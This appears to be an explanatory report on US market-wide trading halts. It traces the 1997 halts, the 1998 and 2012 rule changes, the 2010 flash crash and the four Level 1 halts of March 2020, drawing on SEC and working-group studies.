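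The market also rebounded on the next trading day in October 1989, after a fall of similar size without a halt, so the halts may not have caused the 1997 rebound. But the two declines differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the halts had no effect. Index arbitrage, for example, made up about two-thirds of computer-driven basket selling during the 1989 decline, but only about a tenth in the final 24 minutes of trading on 27 October 1997.

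### How SEC staff studied the day

Levitt asked the SEC's market regulation staff to reconstruct the two days and work out how the halts had affected prices. The staff first used trading and clearing records for the 30 Dow stocks and the ten largest Nasdaq stocks to identify the largest buyers and sellers. They also examined reports on computer-driven orders and large futures positions, then interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and three mutual fund groups. The SEC published their study in September 1998.

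The SEC's economists measured how quickly prices fell and how much it cost to trade. They measured the cost with the effective spread, which is twice the difference between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and best offer. If the best bid is $40.00 and the best offer is $40.20, the midpoint is $40.10, and a purchase at $40.15 has an effective spread of 10 cents. They compared the results with those for 23 October, when prices followed a similar but milder path.

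| Period on 27 October | Average fall in S&P 500 stocks per minute | Effective spread, S&P 500 stocks | Same measure on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 1:03 p.m. to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% | 12.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 3:06 p.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% | 18.1 cents | 9.7 cents |

After the halt, prices fell ten times as fast as they had in the morning, and the effective spread was almost double its level at the same time on 23 October. For the 30 Dow stocks, it rose to 23.4 cents. Trading became more expensive, but this alone doesn't show that the halts were responsible, because spreads usually widen when prices move quickly. The early-afternoon average also covers a lot of variation, since that period included both steep falls and the 70-point recovery.

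The interviews add information about motives but are less reliable about the selling itself. A few traders inferred panic selling from the speed of the fall, yet none reported any in the accounts they handled. Many said that selling eased as the market neared the triggers, but records showed somewhat heavier trading than they described. Traders at these firms were often sceptical of any interference with trading, whereas officials responsible for risk management or small investors tended to view halts more favourably. The firms agreed that the 350-point trigger was too low.

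### Whether the triggers sped the fall

The staff looked for a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster near a trigger because traders hurry to sell before the halt. They judged the evidence mixed for the 350-point trigger. Prices fell faster in the early afternoon than in the morning. Several firms said that customers who had been buying earlier held back as the trigger approached, and a few said that institutions sold somewhat more to get out before the halt.

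However, the Dow came within seven points of the trigger at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered. If fear of a halt had been driving prices, selling would probably have intensified at that point. When the Dow later fell to the trigger, its steepest one-minute drop came at about 2:16, twenty minutes before the halt, and the decline eased briefly at 2:34.

The staff also argued that a rush to sell should have produced a surge in volume, and they saw no appreciable increase. But by their own figures, trading per minute on the New York Stock Exchange rose 60 percent, from about 1.84 million shares in the ten minutes before 2:30 (18.4 million in total) to 2.95 million between 2:30 and 2:36 (17.7 million in total). Computer-driven basket selling also jumped from about 5 percent of the exchange's volume to 27 percent, although the firms responsible said that the approaching trigger had not influenced them.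 The evidence still seems mixed, mainly because of the recovery at 1:59, but the case for a magnet effect is a little stronger than the staff suggested.

The evidence was stronger for the 550-point trigger. Nearly all the firms said it had a powerful magnet effect and that the second halt was virtually inevitable once trading resumed. During the first halt, most traders had assumed that another would follow and end the session. Earlier sellers told a few firms to speed up their selling when the market reopened.

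The threat of an early close may also have moved selling into futures, where orders could be carried out faster. At least one active firm shifted all its remaining hedging from stocks to futures at 3:07. The drop in futures prices then became what the staff called a "billboard", a visible sign that stocks would soon reach the next trigger. Buyers who had stepped in during earlier dips waited for lower prices. But the specialists, the firms then responsible for orderly trading in each New York Stock Exchange stock, bought about twice as many shares as they sold.

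The sharpest one-minute falls came at around 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25, and the decline eased just before 3:30, so even here it did not speed up steadily towards the trigger. The staff concluded that the trigger may have had a magnet effect, but that a single event could not establish one. The firms could not say whether traders feared the trigger itself or the loss of the rest of the trading day. The distinction matters when designing a halt, because an exchange can remove the threat of an early close and still keep the halt.

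### What people did with the 30 minutes

The designers of the 1988 rule had expected firms to use a halt to check their finances and find buyers. On 27 October, no firm in the survey reported a shortage of cash or capital. A few used the time to confirm orders and test their systems, but most waited. The exchange published advance price indications for only a few stocks, because most had no large imbalance between buyers and sellers. The staff considered the halt harmless but of little use, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets called it unnecessary.

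The Working Group also pointed to the speed of the reopening. Half of the S&P 500 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange were trading again within two minutes, and 90 percent within seven. On the morning of 23 October, reaching those proportions had taken six and 14 minutes. Traders at one firm thought the reopening was almost too quick, because they wanted more time to see likely prices before deciding which stocks to buy.

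In *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000) used order records for 100 New York Stock Exchange stocks to reconstruct, at half-hour intervals, the limit order book (the list of limit orders waiting to trade). They compared the results with periods in July and September 1997. Before the halt, the supply of limit orders was not unusually low despite the steep fall in prices.

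During the halt, people placed and cancelled far fewer orders than in comparable periods, and they cancelled more than they placed. The average number of shares in waiting buy orders fell only slightly, from 109,138 to 107,163, but the number of stocks with no waiting buy orders rose from four to 15, while every stock still had sell orders. People tended to cancel orders far below the market price and place new ones closer to it. This gave prices some support near the current level and less further down, and the market soon fell through both levels.

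The halt therefore failed to attract the buyers its designers had hoped for. Investors may not have wanted to buy, or some may not have known they could send orders while trading was stopped, since no halt had been triggered before. The data cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The second problem would be fairly easy to fix by telling people how the halt works.

Goldstein and Kavajecz also tested for a magnet effect at 350 points. They compared the half-hours before 1:59 and 2:36, when the Dow approached the trigger, with an earlier half-hour when it was further away. Investors cancelled unusually large buy orders in the last nine minutes of both approaches, but not in the earlier period. Sell orders at the market price were also frequent, but the earlier period had some similar bursts of selling. Their findings, like those of the SEC staff, are consistent with a magnet effect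 but do not clearly distinguish it from a market that was falling anyway.

Limit orders were scarcest on Tuesday, because many had expired at Monday's close and investors did not replace them. The average gap between the highest buy order and the lowest sell order in the book widened from $0.75 on Monday to $2.90 on Tuesday. The gap between specialists' quoted prices stayed at about 25 cents, because specialists and floor brokers supplied the missing bids and offers. With few sell orders above the market price, there was little to slow the rebound once buying began. The early close may have contributed to the shortage, but investors might have stayed away after such a large fall anyway.

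### The costs of closing early

SEC staff found no need for the early close. Some traders had noticed fewer buyers and gaps between prices, but the staff found no sign in the interviews or trading data that the market was about to break down. Levitt told the Senate in January 1998 that trading systems had not been close to their limits even on the record volume of 28 October. But his staff later found that quotes sometimes arrived late, Nasdaq had to switch off a non-essential message service, and some customers could not reach their online brokers. These problems were much less serious than the failures of 1987.

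The known losses from the early close were small. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and brokers were unsure what to do with customers' unfilled orders. Traders warned that the losses could have been severe on a day when many options expired. For example, an investor who holds stocks to offset an option expiring at the close might be unable to sell them when the option expires. Levitt added that mutual funds need closing prices to value their shares, and that small investors plan on being able to trade until 4 p.m.

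Some firms also blamed the early close for the next day's falls abroad, including 13.7 percent in Hong Kong and 4.3 percent in Tokyo. The staff thought the early close might have contributed, but noted that foreign markets had also fallen after the US declines of 1987, 1989 and 1991, which occurred without a US market-wide halt.

### The rule of April 1998

Regulators concluded from the early close that the triggers had to be higher, that trading should resume in time for a normal close whenever possible, and that the rule needed regular reviews. At a meeting with the exchanges on 21 November 1997, most participants favoured halts at 10 and 20 percent, with the triggers reset at least once a year.

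In January 1998, the exchanges adopted a temporary fix. They would ignore the 350-point trigger from 3 p.m., and the halt at 550 points would last only 30 minutes if it began between 2 and 3 p.m. From 3 p.m., a 550-point fall would still halt trading for an hour and so close the market early. These changes would have made no difference on 27 October, when the Dow reached the triggers at 2:36 and 3:30.

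Levitt then put more pressure on the exchanges, telling the Senate that if the New York Stock Exchange's board did not approve substantially higher triggers on 5 February, the SEC would consult the CFTC about whether to regulate. The two agencies approved a new rule in April, which took effect on the 15th.

| Fall in the Dow | Time reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 2 p.m. | 1-hour halt |
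| 10% | From 2 p.m. until 2:30 p.m. | 30-minute halt |
| 10% | 2:30 p.m. or later | No halt |
| 20% | Before 1 p.m. | 2-hour halt |
| 20% | From 1 p.m. until 2 p.m. | 1-hour halt |
| 20% | 2 p.m. or later | Market closes for the day |
| 30% | Any time | Market closes for the day |

The low triggers were replaced with higher percentages. According to Levitt, halts at 10 and 20 percent would have occurred in only two episodes since 1915, the crashes of October 1929 and October 1987. To keep the point triggers close to these percentages, the New York Stock Exchange would recalculate them at the start of each quarter from the Dow's average close in the previous month. With an average of 7,700, the 10 percent trigger would be 770 points. The triggers could still drift for up to three months. If the Dow rose 10 percent before the next adjustment, 770 points would equal a decline of only 9.1 percent.

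The new triggers were also further apart, at intervals of 10 percent of the previous close. On 27 October 1997, that interval would have been about 770 points instead of 200, so traders waiting out a halt at 10 percent would have had much less reason to treat the next halt as inevitable.

The time-of-day provisions solved most of the early-close problem. Every temporary halt would end by 3 p.m., leaving at least an hour of trading before the normal close. But a fall of 20 percent at 2 p.m. or later would still close the market up to two hours early. Levitt had wanted the exchanges to try to reopen, but they believed that an orderly reopening would be difficult after such a loss. The 30 percent level was for a fall so severe that trading might stop in practice regardless of the rule.

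The futures exchanges adopted nearly the same rule, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange would not let the S&P 500 future fall more than 20 percent in a day. Stocks could fall by up to 30 percent if they reached the 20 percent trigger before 2 p.m. and then reopened, so investors might have been able to sell stocks but not futures at the market price. The regulators urged the exchange to reconsider using the 20 percent limit price to calculate what traders owed each other, but accepted its rules as close enough to those for stocks.

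The new rule also gave less protection late in the day. From 2:30 p.m. until the close, prices could fall almost 20 percent without a market-wide halt. Most of the October 1989 decline had taken place in those 90 minutes.

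## The 2010 flash crash and the change to 7, 13 and 20 percent

The rule of April 1998 stayed in force for 15 years and never halted the market. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, the Dow fell to about 9 percent below its previous close and rebounded within minutes. Some stocks traded at a penny, yet there was no market-wide halt. The exchanges and their regulators decided that the rule should have covered such an event, and they replaced nearly all of its numbers.

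### Twenty-eight minutes without a halt

The steepest part of the fall lasted from 2:32 to 2:45 p.m. A large institution was selling E-mini S&P 500 futures through an algorithm that sent orders automatically. Futures prices dropped, and the prices of stocks and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like stocks, then fell too.

Five days later, the SEC and the CFTC set up a panel of eight advisers to study the crash, including David Ruder, who had helped design the first halts as SEC chairman in 1988. The panel published its conclusions in the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities and Related Exchange Traded* (2011). Some dealers had stopped responding to customers in 1987, but many of the missing buyers in 2010 were high-frequency traders, whose computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. Prices were moving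 extremely fast and some market data arrived late, so many of these firms' programs shut down until senior staff could check and restart them. Traders also stayed out because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would later cancel as errors.

Exchanges had dropped most of the rules that once required market makers to support trading. Market makers that still had to quote prices continuously could do so with stub quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at prices so far from the market that nobody expects them to trade. If every serious buyer of a $40 stock withdraws, a market order to sell matches the only bid left, which may be one cent. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the regulators' final study, describes trades against such quotes at a penny and at $100,000.

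According to FOW, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. during the flash crash, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Up to about 40 million shares traded further from that price. But large declines affected many companies and funds. The MWCB Working Group notes that about 14 percent of securities fell at least 10 percent below their 2:40 price at some point that day.

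The Dow did not reach the 10 percent trigger on 6 May, and trading would have continued even if it had. The 1998 rule allowed no Level 1 halt from 2:30 p.m. onwards, to leave time for a normal close, and the steepest fall began at 2:32. After 2:30, only a 20 percent fall could halt trading, and it would have closed the market for the day. A lower Level 1 trigger would therefore have made no difference unless the exchanges had also moved the 2:30 cut-off.

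Under the current rule, a similar fall would trigger a Level 1 halt, assuming the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow. A halt starting around 2:45 p.m. would last until about 3 p.m., covering most of the time when stocks traded at absurd prices. However, the market recovered without a halt, so the pause might also have kept people from trading after buyers had returned.

### Five seconds in the futures market

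CME's automatic pause in futures trading did work that afternoon. At about 2:45 p.m., it stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds after a rapid fall of 5 percent. New buy orders arrived during the pause, and the price rebounded immediately. The worst trading in individual stocks followed, between about 2:45 and 3 p.m.

The speed of the fall triggered CME's pause, while the market-wide rule measured only how far prices had fallen from the previous close. Trading also restarted automatically after the pause, so buyers' computers could respond within seconds.

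The advisory committee credited CME with the rebound but doubted that five seconds would always be enough. No news on 6 May justified such a sudden fall. If terrible news had caused it, people would have needed time to read it and decide what stocks were worth. CME's system could repeat the pause with a wider price range if buyers stayed away, but the committee feared a series of brief stops in which only algorithms could react. It recommended that futures exchanges consider adding a second, longer stage. These doubts help explain why nobody proposed five-second halts for the whole stock market, although the committee also wanted halts much shorter than an hour.

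### The first single-stock pauses

The quickest reform dealt with individual stocks. According to an SEC investor bulletin, the commission approved a pilot programme in June 2010 of five-minute trading pauses for stocks in the S&P 500. Trading in a stock paused if its price rose or fell by 10 percent or more within five minutes. The exchanges extended the pauses that September to the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and to some exchange-traded products, and in June 2011 to all exchange-listed stocks.

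The pauses began only after a stock had traded at an extreme price, which could be as low as a penny. One mistaken order could therefore stop trading in a stock for five minutes, even if many people still wanted to trade at the usual price.

The limit up-limit down plan addressed this by preventing trades outside a price band and pausing a stock only after 15 seconds at the edge of the band. If the low price comes from a single mistaken order, other traders can often correct it in that time. The SEC approved both the plan and the new market-wide rule on 31 May 2012.

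Price bands can prevent a penny trade on a day when the index barely moves, while a market-wide halt is for a broad decline, in which hundreds of stocks may fall steadily without leaving their bands. On 6 May the market had both problems. Regulators also made it clearer in advance which trades the exchanges would cancel, and they effectively banned stub quotes (SEC, 2011).

### The old rule and the new one

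The exchanges and FINRA filed their proposals on 27 September 2011. The table compares the 1998 rule with the version the SEC approved. The halt lengths come from the SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012).

| | 1998 rule | 2012 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow, 30 companies | S&P 500, 500 companies |
| When exchanges recalculate the triggers | Every quarter | Every day |
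| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 10%, 20% and 30% | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Length of a Level 1 halt | 1 hour before 2 p.m.; 30 minutes from 2 p.m. until 2:30 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Length of a Level 2 halt | 2 hours before 1 p.m.; 1 hour from 1 p.m. until 2 p.m.; rest of the day from 2 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Cut-off for temporary halts | 2:30 p.m. for Level 1, 2 p.m. for Level 2 | 3:25 p.m. for both |
| Repeat halts at Level 1 or 2 | No once-a-day limit | Once a day at each level |

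In June 2010, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, asked the exchanges which index should guide a market-wide halt, according to a follow-up letter from the exchange operator BATS Global Markets. The NYSE gave two reasons for choosing the S&P 500 in its proposal, published in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2011). The first was that the index covers 500 companies instead of the Dow's 30, so it better represents the whole market. The second was that it moves closely with the E-mini future and with SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, so the same measure suits halts in stocks and futures.

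**Daily calculation.** Under the 1998 rule, the NYSE reset the triggers each quarter and rounded them to the nearest 50 points. For July to September 2010, Level 1 was 1,000 points and Level 2 was 2,050, according to Hedgeweek's *NYSE implement new circuit breaker levels* (2010). Level 2 was more than twice Level 1 because of the rounding. The exchanges wanted triggers that reflected current prices, and calculating them daily removed the drift that had caused problems in the 1990s. CME's parent company, CME Group, suggested weekly updates instead.

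The NYSE argued that the events of 6 May showed the 10 percent threshold might be too high, and pointed out that halts had occurred on only one day since 1988. The gaps between levels also shrank, from ten percentage points to six and seven. This partly reversed the 1998 change, but the new gaps were still more than twice as wide as the gap in October 1997, when traders had seen the second halt as inevitable.

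The old trading halts were long partly because the NYSE had once needed that time to reopen its stocks, according to the advisory committee. The committee thought electronic trading had made such long halts unnecessary and feared they could add to uncertainty, so it suggested a first halt as short as ten minutes. The exchanges chose 15 minutes, which the NYSE described as a balance between giving people time to assess the market and letting them trade again. Shorter halts also made the lower triggers easier to accept, because trading would stop more often but for less time. The shortest of the old temporary halts was 30 minutes, according to the approval order, although the MWCB Working Group's later summary describes the change as a cut from 30 minutes to 15.

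The redesign was stricter in that a 20 percent fall now ends trading for the day at any hour. Under the 1998 rule, a fall of that size before 2 p.m. only paused trading. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, objected to this change in his comments to the SEC. He also wanted to keep Level 1 at 10 percent and to base market-wide halts on how quickly prices were falling, as the single-stock pauses did. The exchanges didn't adopt a speed test, so a slow slide to 7 percent triggers a market-wide halt but a 6.9 percent drop in five minutes doesn't.

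Because the new halts were shorter, the exchanges could allow them later in the day. The committee had suggested a cut-off of 3:30 p.m., but a halt that began then would end at 3:45, when the NYSE began to publish imbalances for the closing auction and to restrict changes to orders for it. Moving the cut-off to 3:25 left five minutes for stocks to reopen before then.

The NYSE's proposal gave no separate reason for limiting Levels 1 and 2 to one halt each per day. The limit is probably meant to prevent a series of halts when the index hovers around a trigger. Repeated halts would do little to help people reassess prices and would keep interrupting those who had already done so.

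### How the exchanges arrived at the numbers

The advisory committee asked regulators to consider new percentages, taking into account high-frequency trading and the single-stock pauses, but didn't recommend any itself. NYSE Euronext, the NYSE's parent company, had already sent the committee suggestions for market-wide halts in a letter from its corporate secretary (Kissane, 2010). The NYSE later said the final proposal differed slightly from those suggestions and represented a consensus among the markets.

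In 2021, the MWCB Working Group described how the triggers had moved back and forth since 1988, and said that after the flash crash the industry decided "in effect, to split the difference". The numbers roughly fit that account. The midpoint between the old 10 percent trigger and the 4.5 percent decline at which trading stopped in October 1997 is 7.3 percent. For the second halt, the midpoint between 20 and 7.1 percent is 13.6 percent. The exchanges may instead have started with 20 percent, already the level that closed the market in the afternoon, and divided it into three nearly equal steps. The NYSE's proposal doesn't mention either method.

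Neither the committee's report, the NYSE's proposal nor the SEC's order contains a quantitative model that supports 7, 13 and 20 percent. Such a model might have estimated how many buy orders disappear as an index falls, or how often prices recover without a halt. The SEC's order offers only a count. Since 1962, the S&P 500 would have reached at least the new Level 1 on 13 occasions, or about once every four years. (The MWCB Working Group's later figures imply 12 for about the same period.)

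This count was useful for judging how often halts would interrupt trading, and the SEC concluded that they would remain rare. But it did not show whether a halt on those days would have helped. On this evidence, the exchanges could have defended a first trigger of 6 or 8 percent about as well. The Working Group conceded that "surgical precision" was impossible, but after reviewing more than 30 years of experience, it considered the current levels appropriate.

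The case for changing the old rule was stronger than the case for choosing 7, 13 and 20 percent. The flash crash had shown that trading could break down without a 10 percent fall in the index, and that the cut-off left the last 90 minutes of the day exposed. But one crash was too little evidence for where to set a new trigger, especially since the price bands were about to change how individual stocks would behave in the next crash.

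### When pauses distort the index

Single-stock pauses could also interfere with the market-wide trigger. While a stock is paused, the S&P 500 keeps using its last price, even when buyers would now pay much less.

Pauses in individual stocks may delay a market-wide halt just when selling is most widespread. In a hypothetical case, stocks that make up 80 percent of the index by value are down 5 percent and still trading, while the other 20 percent have paused after falling 10 percent. The index is down 6 percent, since 80 percent of 5 is 4 and 20 percent of 10 is 2. Bad news then arrives, and buyers would pay 18 percent less than the previous close for the paused stocks. If those stocks could trade at that price, the index would be down 7.6 percent and the whole market would halt.

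SIFMA (2011) warned the SEC that pauses in 5 percent of the index's stocks might be enough to distort it, and asked the commission's staff to test this on data. In February 2012, SIFMA recommended an additional market-wide trigger based on the number of single-stock pauses. The detailed version required at least 25 stocks in the S&P 500 to be paused or stuck at their lower price limits, and those stocks to make up 10 percent of the index by value. The value test would prevent trouble in 25 small companies from stopping the whole market.

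CME Group worried that stocks would pause and reopen at different times, leaving traders unsure what the index was worth. NYSE Euronext replied that it was too early to choose a trigger like SIFMA's, because nobody had yet seen the price bands in operation. This objection was fair in 2012, since the trigger could halt the market unnecessarily if the bands turned out to cause many brief, harmless pauses. But waiting left the index vulnerable in a fast, broad decline, the situation the halts were meant for.

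The SEC did not decide whether to add a trigger based on the number of paused stocks. It asked for more comments on how the trigger would work and whether it would make the rule too complicated. Three of the four halts in March 2020 came so soon after the open that many stocks had not yet started trading, so the index again relied partly on old prices. The Working Group nevertheless recommended keeping the rule unchanged, and the rule still has no such trigger.

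### The last 35 minutes and the pilot

The SEC received ten letters from eight commenters, who mostly supported the redesign. Several disliked that the market could fall almost 20 percent without a halt after 3:25 p.m. CME Group, SIFMA and the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, wanted a 13 percent fall after that time to close the market until the next day.

NYSE Euronext answered that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt the close. But these critics were asking for an early close, which would avoid that problem. Investors would, however, again risk losing the end of the trading day after a fairly modest decline, as they had in 1997, and some might sell sooner to avoid it. The SEC pointed out that the old rule already required a decline of at least 20 percent for a late halt. The new cut-off at least shortened the period without a lower trigger from 90 minutes to 35.

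Commenters also disagreed about what should happen after a Level 3 halt. Angel and SIFMA wanted a closing auction, partly to help options traders and mutual funds. CME Group thought an auction in such conditions might cause greater price distortions. CME Group and Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also wanted market-wide halts to cover after-hours trading. Whether halts should apply after hours is still unresolved for the overnight sessions planned for December 2026.

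In May 2012, the exchanges offered to run the new rule as a pilot so they could study these questions in practice. The SEC approved it on 31 May, with a planned start on 4 February 2013. Four days before that date, the NYSE filed to delay it, according to a footnote in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate* (2020). The new rule took effect on 8 April 2013, so the old market-wide rule, with its 10 percent trigger and 2:30 cut-off, had stayed in force for 35 months after the flash crash. The pilot was due to last a year, but the exchanges kept extending it, and it was still running in March 2020.

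## The four Level 1 halts of March 2020

The current rule had been in force for almost seven years before it first halted trading. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and economies began to shut down, the S&P 500 fell to Level 1 on four of eight consecutive trading days. The index has not reached Level 2 or Level 3 under this rule.

Prices had been unsteady for two weeks. In the first three weeks of February, the index moved an average of 0.7 percent a day, but on 3 March it traded over a range of 5.2 percent. The times and percentages below come from the MWCB Working Group's study of the halts, which went to the SEC in March 2021.

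| Date | Halt began | News behind the fall | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Oil prices collapse after Saudi Arabia plans to raise output; virus deaths increase in Italy | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Health authorities declare a pandemic; the US bans most travel from Europe | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | More of the US economy shuts down, despite a weekend cut in interest rates to nearly zero | −12.18% | −12.0% |
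| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Pessimism returns and prices fall across several types of asset | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening. The halt on 16 March came after one second, before the listing exchanges had completed opening auctions in the vast majority of S&P 500 stocks, so most companies' stocks opened 15 minutes late. The index probably fell so fast because some stocks were already trading on other exchanges, whose prices S&P Dow Jones Indices had begun to use after the market turmoil of 24 August 2015. Stocks that had not yet traded still counted at Friday's closing price, so those that had traded must have been down by more than 7 percent on average.

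The index fell further after every halt, although on 9 March it first recovered to a 5.5 percent loss. On 16 March, it came within 0.82 percentage points of the 13 percent decline that triggers Level 2. It had regained some ground during the day but began falling again in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. The day's low was very close to the closing value, so it probably came during this final decline, after 3:25 p.m., when Level 2 no longer applies. If the index had lost another percentage point, it would have fallen through 13 percent while trading continued, the situation that CME Group and others had warned about in 2012.

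The fall on 18 March was much slower. Stocks rose after the opening, turned down at around 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the trigger. After the halt they fell further, then rallied, and this was the only one of the four days on which the index closed above Level 1. On 11 March, it had dropped as much as 6.07 percent and recovered slightly without a halt.

### How the halts ran

On all four days, the NYSE opened its conference call with the other markets and the regulators before the index reached the trigger. The halt messages worked as planned, and more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, but there were delays in options and futures.

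The options exchanges had to halt about 900,000 separate contracts. Over the four days, they cancelled about 5,000 trades executed after a halt had begun, including roughly 4,800 on Nasdaq's options markets. Nasdaq has since changed its systems to remove the delay in halting trading, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the rule permanent.

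CME staff manually stopped trading in index futures about a minute after each trigger. Across the four halts, people traded about 4,400 futures and options on futures during these delays, and CME cancelled none of those trades. If a trader bought a future and an offsetting stock option just after a halt began, the options exchange might have cancelled the option trade, leaving the trader with only the future. The MWCB Working Group recommended that all markets reduce the number of trades they report after a halt begins.

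Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and every other security within 30 minutes. Including the 15-minute halt itself, trading stopped for at most 30 minutes in any S&P 500 stock and 45 minutes in any other security. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March, perhaps because they had been trading all morning and had fallen gradually, and because firms had practice from the earlier halts.

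Members of the group from trading firms said the first halt had caused some uncertainty because exchanges handled orders and reopening auctions differently. On 18 March, for example, three of Cboe's exchanges accepted new orders throughout the halt, but its BZX exchange rejected orders in its own listed securities until five minutes before the scheduled end. Some investors may not have known during the 1997 halts that they could send orders, but in 2020 another halt followed within days, which gave investors another chance to learn the procedure.

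The system also relied on a single company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, to calculate the S&P 500. The company calculates the index separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London and checks that the results agree. The MWCB Working Group still considered this a single point of failure because all three centres belong to the company. It recommended a backup run by a separate organisation, which the company said it intended to set up. A year later, the SEC still described the backup as a plan.

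The March halts also did not test Level 3. In 2019, while preparing for a trial run, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways on the day after a Level 3 halt. They also found that one of the processors would have rejected the official closing prices from the listing exchanges. They fixed both problems in March 2020 and successfully tested the new reopening procedures that September. A real Level 3 halt before then would probably have caused considerable confusion, even if trading had stopped on time.

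### Why the futures limit hid prices

The E-mini S&P 500 future had reached its 5 percent overnight limit before each of the three morning halts. If the index closes at 3,000, the futures floor is 2,850 and the Level 1 threshold is 2,790. A future stuck at 2,850 shows that traders expect stocks to open at least 5 percent lower, but not whether they would pay 2,840, which would mean a bad opening without a halt, or only 2,700, which would mean a halt almost immediately.

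Traders could still get some idea of market prices from SPY, the large S&P 500 fund, because it trades before the stock market's regular opening. The gap between its highest and lowest price before 9:30 averaged 0.66 percent in January and was about 10 percent on 16 March. But the E-mini is the most heavily traded product linked to the index, so the E-mini's price limit removed the best source of information when people most needed it.

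A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms began examining the halt rules in late 2019. After the March halts, it asked CME to widen its overnight futures limit from 5 to 7 percent, matching Level 1, and to reopen futures five minutes before stocks during a halt. CME made both changes on 12 October 2020. The MWCB Working Group, which continued the task force's work, considered lowering Level 1 to 5 percent to match the old futures limit, but rejected this because low triggers had caused trouble in the 1990s.

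With the wider limit, futures trading 6 percent down before the opening suggest that stocks may avoid a halt, while futures stuck at 7 percent make a halt very likely. Futures at the limit still can't show how far beyond 7 percent the market would fall, which would have mattered a great deal on 16 March. The earlier reopening of futures may help more on such days, because it gives the market as a whole a price before the stock auctions. No halt has tested either change yet.

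### Did the halts calm trading?

The MWCB Working Group compared the four halt days with January 2020, when trading was calm, and with the other days in the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May. It examined reopening auctions, the number of shares available at the best prices, short-term price movements and single-stock pauses.

Auction volumes suggest that halts soon after the opening did not drive orders away. The reopening auctions were somewhat smaller than normal opening auctions, but many stocks had already held an opening auction that morning. When the group combined the two auctions for the three early halts, total volume was close to January's. On 16 March, when most stocks did not open until after the halt, the auctions were about as large as January's opening auctions.

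The group concluded that the halts had not made liquidity "evaporate". But comparing with January is a fairly weak test, because investors wanted to trade much more in March. Pre-opening trading in SPY, for example, was roughly five to nine times as heavy on the halt days as in January.

The five firms most active in January also accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions, for nearly every type of security. The group saw this as evidence that the firms were important suppliers of liquidity. It also suggests that the reopenings depended heavily on a few firms. The SEC cautioned that it was unclear how much of this trading was for the firms themselves rather than their customers.

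The group also measured quoted size, the number of shares available at the best bid and the best offer. It was generally lower on the mornings of the early halts, but that may be because many stocks had not opened. The 18 March halt is more informative because it came later in the day. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., just before that halt, quoted size was close to January's level for most types of security.

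By this measure liquidity was about normal, which was reassuring about the state of the market but makes the halt harder to justify, since the rule is meant for declines that may exhaust liquidity. Goldstein and Kavajecz had similarly found no unusual shortage of limit orders before the first halt of 1997. However, the comparison leaves out orders further from the best price, and those may have been scarcer in March 2020.

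The main evidence that the market calmed after the halts comes from quote volatility, which measures how far the midpoint between the best bid and best offer moves from one second to the next. Quote volatility was generally higher on the halt days than in January or on the other turbulent days that spring, but it dropped quickly after the reopening auctions. For stocks, it settled at about the level of the other turbulent days. For exchange-traded funds, it returned almost to January's level, apart from brief spikes on 12 and 18 March. In its conclusions, the MWCB Working Group overstated the result for stocks by writing that quote volatility had settled near January's level, without limiting this to funds.

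Single-stock pauses after the reopening were less reassuring. Except on 18 March, more securities paused because their prices rose too fast than because they fell too fast. Pauses were most common on 16 March, when the fewest stocks had opened before the halt. The group explained that prices were rebounding from steep falls at the opening. But investors who sold those stocks in the reopening auction probably received less than they could have a few minutes later.

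The auction rules may have had some effect on how often trading in funds paused. Pauses were more common among funds whose listing exchange did not extend the auction when the price fell outside a collar. NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX already extended such auctions in March 2020, and Nasdaq has since adopted a similar procedure. The comparison is only suggestive, because funds on different exchanges may differ in other ways.

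The group concluded that the halts appeared to have had "the intended effect of calming volatility in the market, without causing harm". Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, which ran the halts, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. Their knowledge of the system put them in a good position to spot technical faults, but they were also judging their own system, and the group had no independent members to challenge its more favourable interpretations.

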